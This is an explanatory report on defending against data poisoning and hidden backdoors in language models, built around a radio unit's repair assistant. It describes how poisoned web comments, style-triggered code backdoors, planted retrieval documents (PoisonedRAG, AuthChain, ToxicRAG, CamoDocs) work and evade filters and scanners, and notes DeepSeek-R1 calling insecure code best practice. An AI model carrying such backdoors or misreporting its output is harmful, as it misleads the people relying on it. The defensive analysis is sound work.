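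They then tested the effect of poisoned comments by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time when trained without poisoned comments and 71.5% of the time when they made up 0.1% of its training tokens.

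Instruction training, a form of fine-tuning, removed most of that difference. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the gap in the planted preference between poisoned and clean versions fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 to 7.4. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, the larger model kept a gap of 2.3 points. That dose is still roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers tested.

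Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived later training better in larger models. The two teams planted different things and measured them differently, so the results need not conflict. Possibly, a triggered command stays inactive during clean training, while a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, where training can weaken it. Nobody has tested both on the same models. A false timeout that the model gives to everyone resembles the planted preference, which is mildly encouraging. But an attacker who ties the false value to the name of one relay site is using a trigger made of ordinary text, the more successful kind in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

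### A measured case of harmful advice in medicine

The closest published test of plausible bad advice comes from medicine. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. The hospital system NYU Langone quotes the senior researcher, Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon there, as saying that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

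*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A hospital that compared models by their benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues also found that their poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining stayed within one point of the clean models' scores.

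Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers using biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The software looks for the answer's medical claims in the graph and raises an alarm if it finds no support for one. It caught 91.9% of the harmful material and missed about one harmful item in twelve. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7% out of a possible 100%.

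For engineering, the most useful part of this result is that a very low dose of false statements in ordinary prose changed a model's advice without changing its test scores. Nothing about that is particular to medicine, but the size of the effect may differ in other fields. The web holds a great deal of correct text about common diseases, which competes with any falsehood, but it may hold only a few pages about a particular field radio. A planted page about the radio would face less competition, though a developer's crawl is also less likely to collect it.

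The knowledge graph will be harder to copy. Medicine has large shared databases in which drug names and diseases mean the same thing in every hospital. No comparable public database covers field radios, and the right timeout can change with the software version or the size of the network. An engineering organisation would have to build its own table of approved settings for each version and keep it up to date. Unlike a hospital, it can try a doubtful value on test equipment under a realistic load before anyone depends on it.

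### Fixed copies and hashes

A developer's first protection is to make sure it trains on the same data somebody examined. This was not guaranteed for many image datasets, which were lists of web addresses. Each user downloaded the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list's compilers had looked at them. By then, some of the addresses had lapsed and anyone could buy them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They bought some lapsed addresses to watch the traffic, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

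The defence is to publish a hash with each item. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character or pixel changes the code. A user who downloads the file recomputes the hash and discards the file if the two differ. After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes.

Checking images against their original hashes detects changes, but it also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues checked a set of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, many of which websites had resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep those images, but an attacker can also alter an image in ways that pass the looser check.

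The periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers train on had a different weakness, because an attacker could time an edit to land just before the copy was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in such a copy, if account bans and editing limits didn't prevent it. They proposed delaying each copy's release and applying trusted editors' corrections first. In the editing history they studied, about half of the reversals came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. A delay helps much less against a small technical error that no editor notices.

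Neither method can establish that the original was true. If the first copy of a page already recommends 3 seconds, a matching hash shows only that the recommendation has not changed. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl as a whole has no trusted original to compare against. A fixed copy is still worth keeping, because an investigator who later suspects a page can see exactly what the model was trained on.

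### Provenance records and limits on each source

A provenance record for web text would include at least the address, the date of the crawl and the part of the page the text came from. The part of the page matters because current filters judge a page as a whole. If a respected electronics magazine publishes a sound article and a stranger adds a false comment under it, the article's quality helps the comment pass the filter.

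Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could use such records to remove comments before training or filter them more strictly, to give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and to compare successive crawls of a page to flag new comments. They did not measure how much poison any of these methods would catch. Removing comments would close the route they studied, but a rule against text from strangers would also remove useful technical advice. When a manual doesn't cover a fault, the only public answer is often another technician's reply on a forum.

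An accurate record can also mislead. Sites that take part in Poison Fountain forward crawlers' requests to the service and return its output under their own addresses. The record would then name an ordinary site whose human visitors see ordinary pages.

A developer can cap how much text any one site contributes, which stops a single publisher from flooding the corpus. Carlini and colleagues also discuss accepting a claim only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them, but they leave the details to future work. Both ideas are weakest against comments, because one person can post them on thousands of unrelated sites. Requiring several independent sources would also discard correct facts about rare equipment, because such facts often appear in only one place.

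### Filters that judge the writing

Filters remove most web pages, including most poisoned ones, but they don't select for poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, 28.8% of pages with comments passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% of pages survived when the researchers inserted poison, compared with 7.2% when they left the original comments in place. They judged that the poison made no significant difference. The language filters mostly remove pages that are not in English, so they don't hinder an attacker who writes on English-language sites. An attacker could also make up for the poison that is filtered out by posting more.

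The researchers also simulated an adaptive attacker by having a language model revise false comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The revised comments did not pass the filters significantly more often. There was little room for improvement, since fluent false text already passed about as often as ordinary comments.

Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public curation steps behind StarCoder2, a family of models that write programs. The hand check had found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code samples, but the pipeline kept 93.6% of the code, nearly as much as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, not web pages, so the faulty code would reach the pipeline only if someone first uploaded it to a repository.

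A developer could replace these rules with a language model that interprets the text, but its verdicts may differ from those of human checkers. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the checkers agreed with one another at 0.92. A stronger model with access to documentation, or one that could run the code, might do better, but the cost of running it on trillions of tokens would still be a problem.

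Filters have also failed on much smaller datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a fine-tuning set of mathematics problems, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. At most settings, these filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect, and it missed most of them. The attack was designed to extract private data, not to plant bad advice, but a program that looks for unusual text would also have little to detect in a repair ticket that differs from a good one by a single digit.

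### Removing duplicates and rewriting

Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so. Developers already do it because repeated text wastes training, and it should stop an attacker who posts the same paragraph ten thousand times. But it does very little against varied text. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their filters, it did not change how much poison survived. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and found that 98% were unique, because the service generates new text for every request.

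Some developers change the data more deeply by having a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with four kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page a paragraph at a time. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and text designed to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. In poison meant to make a model give harmful answers, the trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70.0%.

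False claims in normal prose survived much more often, in 65.3% of documents. A faithful paraphrase should keep a text's meaning, including its false claims. A model asked to improve a page about the field radio would probably fix the grammar and leave the false 3-second timeout unchanged.

Rewriting therefore defends well against the attack that Souly and colleagues measured but poorly against planted advice. This difference also weakens a common way of combining the two studies, because the 250-document threshold was measured on gibberish, which rewriting almost eliminates, and no threshold is known for the false claims most likely to survive. Rewriting may also do little against triggers made of ordinary words, such as the name of a relay site, which a good paraphrase would tend to keep.

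### Curated collections for specialist models

An organisation can avoid much of the open web by training a specialist model on chosen documents. Medical researchers have tried this for years. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, notes that training on specialist text has consistently improved performance across many tasks. Its examples include models trained on biomedical articles or de-identified patient records. It also warns that clinical models remain exposed to targeted poisoning. Clinical researchers often start with a model that someone else has trained and shared, because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so the data used in that earlier training still affects the specialist model.

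The same would be true of the radio unit. Its manuals and tickets contain far too little text to pretrain a modern language model, so it can only fine-tune an existing one. But its dataset is small enough for people to read. A technician can compare every timeout in several thousand tickets with the approved value, using a script for most of the comparisons. Hashes also suit this material better than they suit the web, because a manual should not change between official releases.

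The unit should not rely on good tickets to cancel the effect of a few bad ones. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can even strengthen the effect of poison. The planted behaviour was to answer someone called Michael in German. One small model never did so after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, and over a wide range of doses it learned the behaviour only when the researchers mixed in clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, large amounts of clean data did weaken the effect. With 1,500, the highest rate of the behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the researchers added up to 400,000 clean examples.

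A habit of answering in German is again much simpler than a plausible technical error, and these figures don't show how many false tickets would change a timeout. They do give reason to doubt that thousands of good tickets make a bad one harmless. For a set this small, correcting the tickets one by one is safer than adding good ones to outnumber the bad.

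## Checking a model from an outside supplier for hidden triggers

Nobody can proofread a finished model the way a technician can proofread several thousand repair tickets. The model reaches the radio unit as files containing billions of numbers, and no single number holds the timeout. The unit can still check where the files came from, examine any fine-tuning data the supplier provides, and run the model to see how it behaves. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the supplier's machines, the unit usually sees only its answers.

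### Why a backdoored model passes its benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and buyers compare models by their average scores. A backdoor lowers the score only on questions that contain its trigger. Suppose an attacker has chosen the name of a relay site as the trigger, and one of the 500 questions in an acceptance test names that site. If the backdoor makes the model get that question wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. If no question names the site, the score doesn't fall.

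Standard coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP also don't measure security. They run short Python functions written by the model to check that each one does its job, and a function can pass even if it accepts input that would let an attacker take over the machine. To measure security, a buyer needs a separate check, such as static analysis, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it.

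These analysers can label thousands of programs in an afternoon, and no comparable tool exists for repair instructions, so the best evidence about planted advice comes from coding models.

### A programmer's formatting as the trigger

Two attacks shaped this research. TrojanPuzzle (2023) varied its planted examples so that the dangerous code did not repeat in one fixed form, and CodeBreaker (2024) used a language model to disguise the dangerous code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that common code scanners could still catch TrojanPuzzle's planted flaws but missed CodeBreaker's.

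A trigger works only if it appears in the victim's prompts, and few programmers will happen to type a rare phrase. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, avoided this problem by using code layout as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a program that standardises spacing and line breaks. A coding assistant reads the file the programmer is working on, so the formatter's style enters the prompt without anyone deliberately adding it. Of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, excluding those without code or outside contributors, 68% enforce some style.

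The researchers trained models to complete functions safely in unformatted files and to write a chosen type of flaw in files formatted with a tool called Yapf. They tested them on files generated in the same way as the training data, on real files related to the flaw, and on real files picked at random. For their main model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, the share of completions containing the flaw was:

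| Planted flaw | Generated files, trigger style | Related real files, trigger style | Random real files, trigger style | Related real files, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| Running a stranger's system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 3.6% |
| Running a stranger's script in a web page | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 9.5% |
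| Running a stranger's database commands | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The first figure, which the paper's abstract gives as 95%, is close to a best case because those test files came from the same process as the training files. The 90.9% on related real files is a better guide to what a programmer would encounter, though for database commands the attack mostly failed on real code. The comparison is between formatted and unformatted files, so it does not show that the model would behave well for someone using a different formatter.

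According to the abstract, the loss on standard coding tests is under 5%, but the detailed results are somewhat worse. The model with the unchecked-input flaw fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The one with the database flaw lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. A buyer who saw only the poisoned model's scores would find nothing odd about 80%. Testing the original Qwen model as well would reveal the drop, though legitimate fine-tuning can also lower scores by a few points.

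This attacker needs a lot of control over the model but none over the victim's prompts. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an openly available model, publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure, and a programmer who then chooses it. Their result is much weaker evidence about an outsider who slips a few files into somebody else's dataset. They used between about 13,600 and 32,700 training examples for each flaw, half of them poisoned. When they mixed such a set with about 100,000 ordinary files in a single round of training, the smaller model they tried behaved just like the original. The attack needed a more elaborate training procedure, which an outsider could not impose.

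Asking for secure code in the prompt made almost no difference. Scanning the output would have helped, depending on the scanner. Tran and colleagues counted a completion as flawed only when CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it, so a customer running the same CodeQL checks would have found every flaw in the table. They also tried Meta's CodeShield on a smaller poisoned model, where it caught about 74% of the system-command flaws and none of the other three types they tested.

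Style triggers also work in ordinary prose. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to legal, informal or poetic writing. Technicians who write in shorthand under pressure could set off an informal-style trigger without using any unusual words.

### Code that gets worse when irrelevant words change

Researchers have also found that some released models change the code they write in response to details that should not matter. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known case. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and changed only the standing instructions, which mentioned who the code was for. It tried 121 combinations of customer and place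 and repeated each task five times.

19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt mentioned no customer or place, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one program for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into invalid PHP code, yet described the result as following PayPal's best practices.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each combination produced 250 programs, so the gap is about 20 flawed programs. If the programs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 30, and CrowdStrike had 120 combinations to compare with the baseline. It does not report whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The wider pattern is more convincing. Several names that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, were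 associated with significantly less secure code, and the same bias appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Another AI model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable programs correctly in 91% of 85 cases that a person also scored.

Certain words make R1's code worse, which someone looking only at its output could easily mistake for a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line linked those words with negative qualities, and that this association then affected its code.

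Hidden triggers can arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It describes "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one. To show that someone planted a trigger deliberately, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as the training data or the developer's records. The buyer can reject the model without that evidence, because a model that writes worse code for one customer is unsuitable for that customer whatever the reason.

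*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested different wording and found no such effect. It compared code that six models wrote from prompts with and without the vocabulary of eight industries, including defence, communications and nuclear power. Static analysers flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from the industry prompts, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's result, because the prompts contained no politically sensitive names. With about 240 programs per industry, the study could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, slightly larger than the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

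It also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The industry prompts changed the task as well as the vocabulary, for instance by requiring two functions where the neutral prompt required one. When the researchers changed only the terms, the rate was 13.2%. They also had people check 90 programs from categories where the analysers had flagged nothing, and 24 were vulnerable.

### Origin, files and fine-tuning data

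An acceptance procedure should begin with the model's origin, because checking it takes little effort and rules out some attacks completely. The unit should get the files from the developer's own account, compare their hashes with the published ones, and verify the digital signature, if there is one, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. These checks catch a file that somebody altered after publication, but they would not catch the attack in *Poison with Style*, in which the attacker is the publisher and every hash matches. The unit therefore also needs to know who trained the original model, who fine-tuned it and on what data. If nobody can say who fine-tuned the model, using the original is usually safer.

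A model's files can be dangerous before the model answers anything. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in the files, which may run as soon as someone loads them, from a backdoor in the model's weights. Ordinary malware scanners check for malicious code but cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. The unit should scan the files and load them first on a machine with no access to anything important. It should also read any prompt templates in the package, since the attacker that Tran and colleagues describe publishes templates with the model.

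Fine-tuning data deserves a closer look than anything else the supplier provides, because people and programs can read it. If it contains code, the unit can run more than one static analyser over it. Recent language models can also help find disguised flaws. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-5 identified some of the flaws that CodeBreaker had disguised specifically from GPT-4. For repair tickets, the comparison with approved settings matters most, but a simple count can also help. If every ticket that names one relay site recommends 3 seconds and the others recommend 30, someone should find out why. Such a count can reveal a trigger that is a name or phrase but would miss one that is a writing style.

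A dataset can look clean in a spot check and still do harm. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested succeeded completely when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The model was CodeBERT, which is older and much smaller than current assistants, and its task was to summarise code, so the figure may not carry over to them. In a set of 5,000 tickets, 1% would be 50, and a reviewer who read 50 tickets at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no poisoned ones. Spectral signature methods look for examples that stand out in the model's internal representation of the data. They can direct a reviewer to suspicious tickets, but they don't make it safe to skip the others when the set is small enough to check in full.

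### Comparing models and changing the question

The next step is to compare the model's output with another model's. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the original is a useful comparison because any difference must come from the fine-tuning or the settings. In one version of the attack by Tran and colleagues, with Google's code style as the trigger, the poisoned model wrote system-command flaws in 54.3% of unformatted files, compared with 18.1% for the original. The flaws appeared so often without the trigger that a security test would have exposed the backdoor.

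Comparing the model with the original does not help if the problem was already in the original. The unit then needs a model with a separate history, which a different company name does not guarantee. The smaller DeepSeek model in CrowdStrike's study was built on one of Meta's Llama models but had learned from R1's answers. It shared R1's bias, so comparing the two would have made the bias look normal.

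Both models should then answer many versions of the same question in which only irrelevant details differ. A coding team can submit the same file unformatted and in several common styles. The radio unit can ask about the restart fault at each relay site, in full sentences and in shorthand, and with different dates and names. A script can extract the recommended timeout and compare it with the approved value for that site, since some sites may need a different value.

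Smaller effects take more questions to detect. At the rates in the table above, 20 related files would produce about 18 flawed completions in the trigger style and one without it, so 20 files are enough to show the difference. A tester would need roughly 400 programs for each wording to reliably detect a change from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's test. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a single odd answer is weak evidence unless it recurs when the question is repeated.

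Testers may come across a backdoor by using only part of its trigger phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that parts of a trigger phrase often set off a backdoor. In the smallest model they tried, a single token from the phrase was enough about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, though, that an adaptive attacker could train the model to ignore partial matches. A trigger that combines several ordinary conditions, such as one site, one software version and an urgent tone, would also be hard to find, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added condition.

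### What current scanners can find

Backdoor scanners try to find planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one that relies on backdoored models often memorising the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings. It collects fragments that recur in the output and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer changes. Finally, it tests whether the ten most suspicious fragments cause bad behaviour.

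CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues, examines a model's answers and doesn't need its files. Once a poisoned model has begun the planted code, it tends to write the rest even without the trigger. The scanner therefore takes 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code, adds each possible first token in turn, and lets the model continue. It groups the results by structure, ignoring details such as variable names, and uses a language model to check whether any recurring structure contains a particular flaw.

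A third approach, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), is to compare how fine-tuning changed the model's weights with how it changed the weights of models known to be clean.

| Scanner | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 that gave a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Up to 14 billion parameters |
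| Yan and colleagues | Answers from the model, a list of flaws to look for and suitable prompts | Over 97% accuracy across 117 models, clean ones included | Substantially fewer than earlier methods | Coding models of up to 34 billion parameters |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The files before and after fine-tuning, and clean models for comparison | 50 of 50 in one test | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction | Small models |

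These rates are high, but the tests were narrow. The 41 models in the first row all had essentially the same backdoor, which made them repeat one hostile sentence after one fixed marker. None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about one in five. Yan and colleagues tested three types of flaw that they had named in advance, and their four attacks did not include the one in *Poison with Style*. That attack would probably be harder to find, because its models learned from thousands of different flawed functions rather than one recurring piece of code. The false alarms in the third row came from clean models the researchers had trained more slowly than the others, an ordinary choice that a buyer might not know about.

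Scanners often do worse outside their own developers' experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for a fixed planted reply, and it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three families on which they could finish running it. Its developers had reported higher rates. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with that trigger. The experiment did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger made of topic and tone leaves far fewer traces than a fixed phrase. Some scanners instead flag clean models. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in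 Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled them "suspicious", so a buyer could not rely on that label to identify a backdoored model.

Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem. The Microsoft scanner and CodeScan, which came out soon afterwards, made progress on detecting fixed trigger phrases and known coding flaws, but the conclusion still holds for triggers based on style or meaning.

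Even a good scanner's alarms need checking, because backdoored models may be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose that one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would raise about ten false alarms and at most one true one, so a flagged model would have only about an 8% chance of being backdoored. The Microsoft scanner makes checking fairly easy because it lists possible triggers that a person can try. If one works, the simplest response is to use another model, since nobody can yet be sure that a backdoor has been completely removed.

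For the radio unit, the scanner's main weakness is its final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one version that detects a fixed reply and another that detects an increase in vulnerable code. Neither would detect a timeout of 3 seconds in an otherwise normal answer. The unit knows the approved value, so it could write its own version that puts each suspicious fragment in front of the restart question and counts the answers that recommend anything other than 30. This would work only if the scanner had already found the right fragment, and two of the signs it uses, predictable wording and a changed answer, may be faint when only one digit differs.

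## Protecting the document store and the assistant's saved memory

A model with no backdoor will still recommend 3 seconds if its only source is a false repair ticket containing that figure. The radio unit can keep the ticket out of its document store, stop the search from selecting it, or limit its effect on the answer. In a small technical store, controlling what enters matters most, because later filters often cannot tell a false ticket from a true one.

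### What a poisoned passage has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. Call the document store S, the question q, the poisoned passage p and the false answer f. Top(q, S + p) stands for the few passages nearest to the question once p is in the store. Model(q, p) stands for the model's answer when p is its only source. The conditions are:

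- **Retrieval:** p is in Top(q, S + p).
- **Generation:** Model(q, p) = f.

The generation condition applies to p alone, on the assumption that a passage that misleads the model by itself will probably also mislead it when other passages are present. But the attack succeeds only if Model(q, Top(q, S + p)) = f, and legitimate passages in the same context can prevent that.

Zou and colleagues tested passages built to meet only one condition. Planted texts that only repeated the question always came up in the search, but they produced the false answer just 3% of the time on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Texts that stated the falsehood, with nothing added to help the search find them, made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine several facts, texts of this second kind succeeded every time.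 An ordinary-looking ticket about the restart fault would probably meet the retrieval condition just by being about the fault.

### Five planted texts in a store of millions

For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the two benchmarks above and 100 from MS-MARCO, which uses web documents. They made up a wrong answer to each question, wrote five texts supporting it, and added those texts to stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. Their simulated attacker could not read the store or ask the assistant questions. Across eight models, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions.

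The size of the store gave little protection because the model answers only from what the search returns. For each question, the software retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received only poisoned passages. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages, at most a tenth of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

Other simple defences did worse:

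- Rewording the question before the search lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Perplexity did not separate the planted texts from honest ones, because a language model had written them in fluent prose.
- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because each planted text had its own wording.

Average accuracy would not have revealed the attack either. The researchers also asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and the planted texts changed none of the answers.

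These were questions such as who runs a company. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are far behind those in use today. The scoring counted as a success any answer that contained the false one. When people checked GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions, they found a success rate of 92% instead of 97%.

### Fewer documents and better disguises

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced the attack to one document per question. Its method, AuthChain, produces a document that covers every part of the question and claims the backing of a respected institution. AuthChain succeeded on average 78% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 45% to 60% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one document.

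In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) present the false answer as an update. The planted document states that the old answer used to be accepted and describes invented events that changed it. This disguise would suit a technical store, where settings do change between software versions. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, but most of the stores were tiny. The Natural Questions store held 100 poisoned documents and at most 127 honest passages, so more than 40% of it was poisoned. With MS-MARCO, where the store held 9,139 honest passages, the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of questions.

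*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple filter kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two similar older attacks below 12%. PoisonedRAG puts the target question into each planted text so that the search will find it, and the filter drops any passage that closely repeats the question. The researchers then made documents that omit the question and mix the false claim with harmless text on the same subject. With the same filter in place, planting ten of these documents per question succeeded on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions, but on only 26% to 28% of MS-MARCO questions.

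They also tested two commercial models, but only on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven defences, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures probably overstate how effective the attack is, since the open models resisted it much better on the other two benchmarks.

This camouflage works better on software than on people. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about a musician mentions Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell for no reason, even after a step meant to keep the text readable. A technician who opened a ticket like that would notice the unrelated names.

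| Attack | Planted texts per question | Honest texts in the store | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Vicuna | 88% to 99% |
| AuthChain (Chang and colleagues) | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 74% to 90% |
| ToxicRAG (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61% to 91% |
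| CamoDocs (Jung and colleagues) | 10 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mixtral, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% to 63%, averaged over seven defences |

All four teams used benchmark questions with short factual answers. None asked for a setting inside a repair procedure, and none tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The results could understate the risk to the radio unit. A model may have learned in training who runs a famous company, which gives it some basis for rejecting a false passage, but it is unlikely to have learned the right timeout on a private network. The results could also overstate the risk, because the attacker would need a way to write to the unit's store. *One Shot Dominance* leaves open how well its attack would work on specialised stores with strict checks or tight access controls.

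### Deciding what may enter the store

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, sorts defences into four stages: retrieval, re-ranking, writing the answer and tracing the cause afterwards. All of these come after a bad text has entered the store. The unit decides what its store contains, so it can try to keep bad texts out in the first place. It has no such control over pages the assistant retrieves live from the web.

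The unit can divide the document store into collections and limit who can write to each. Only one or two named people can add or replace manuals. Technicians can write tickets, but the assistant cannot search a new ticket until a second person approves it. Tickets created from incoming email wait in a separate queue. The assistant's own account can read the store but not write to it, so an instruction hidden in a log cannot make the assistant file a false ticket.

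**Review.** A person who skims twenty tickets will probably miss one wrong digit. The script that compares fine-tuning tickets with the approved values can check each new ticket too, and someone who knows the radio can review any that differ. A difference doesn't prove an attack, since the technician may have found a real exception or the table may be out of date. *One Shot Dominance* also recommends watching for groups of new documents that support the same claim, or that appeal to authority in similar wording. In the radio unit, such a group might be three tickets about one rare fault code, all filed from one login in the same week.

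**Signed manuals.** The unit should verify the manufacturer's digital signature before the software splits a manual into passages. The signature covers the original file, but the assistant searches a database of copied passages, which someone could alter without changing the file. To detect such changes, the unit can record a hash of each passage when it imports the manual and check the passage against that hash at retrieval. Captions that a model has written for diagrams need a separate check because the manufacturer never signed them. An outdated manual also keeps its valid signature, so the unit needs a list of which manual applies to which software version.

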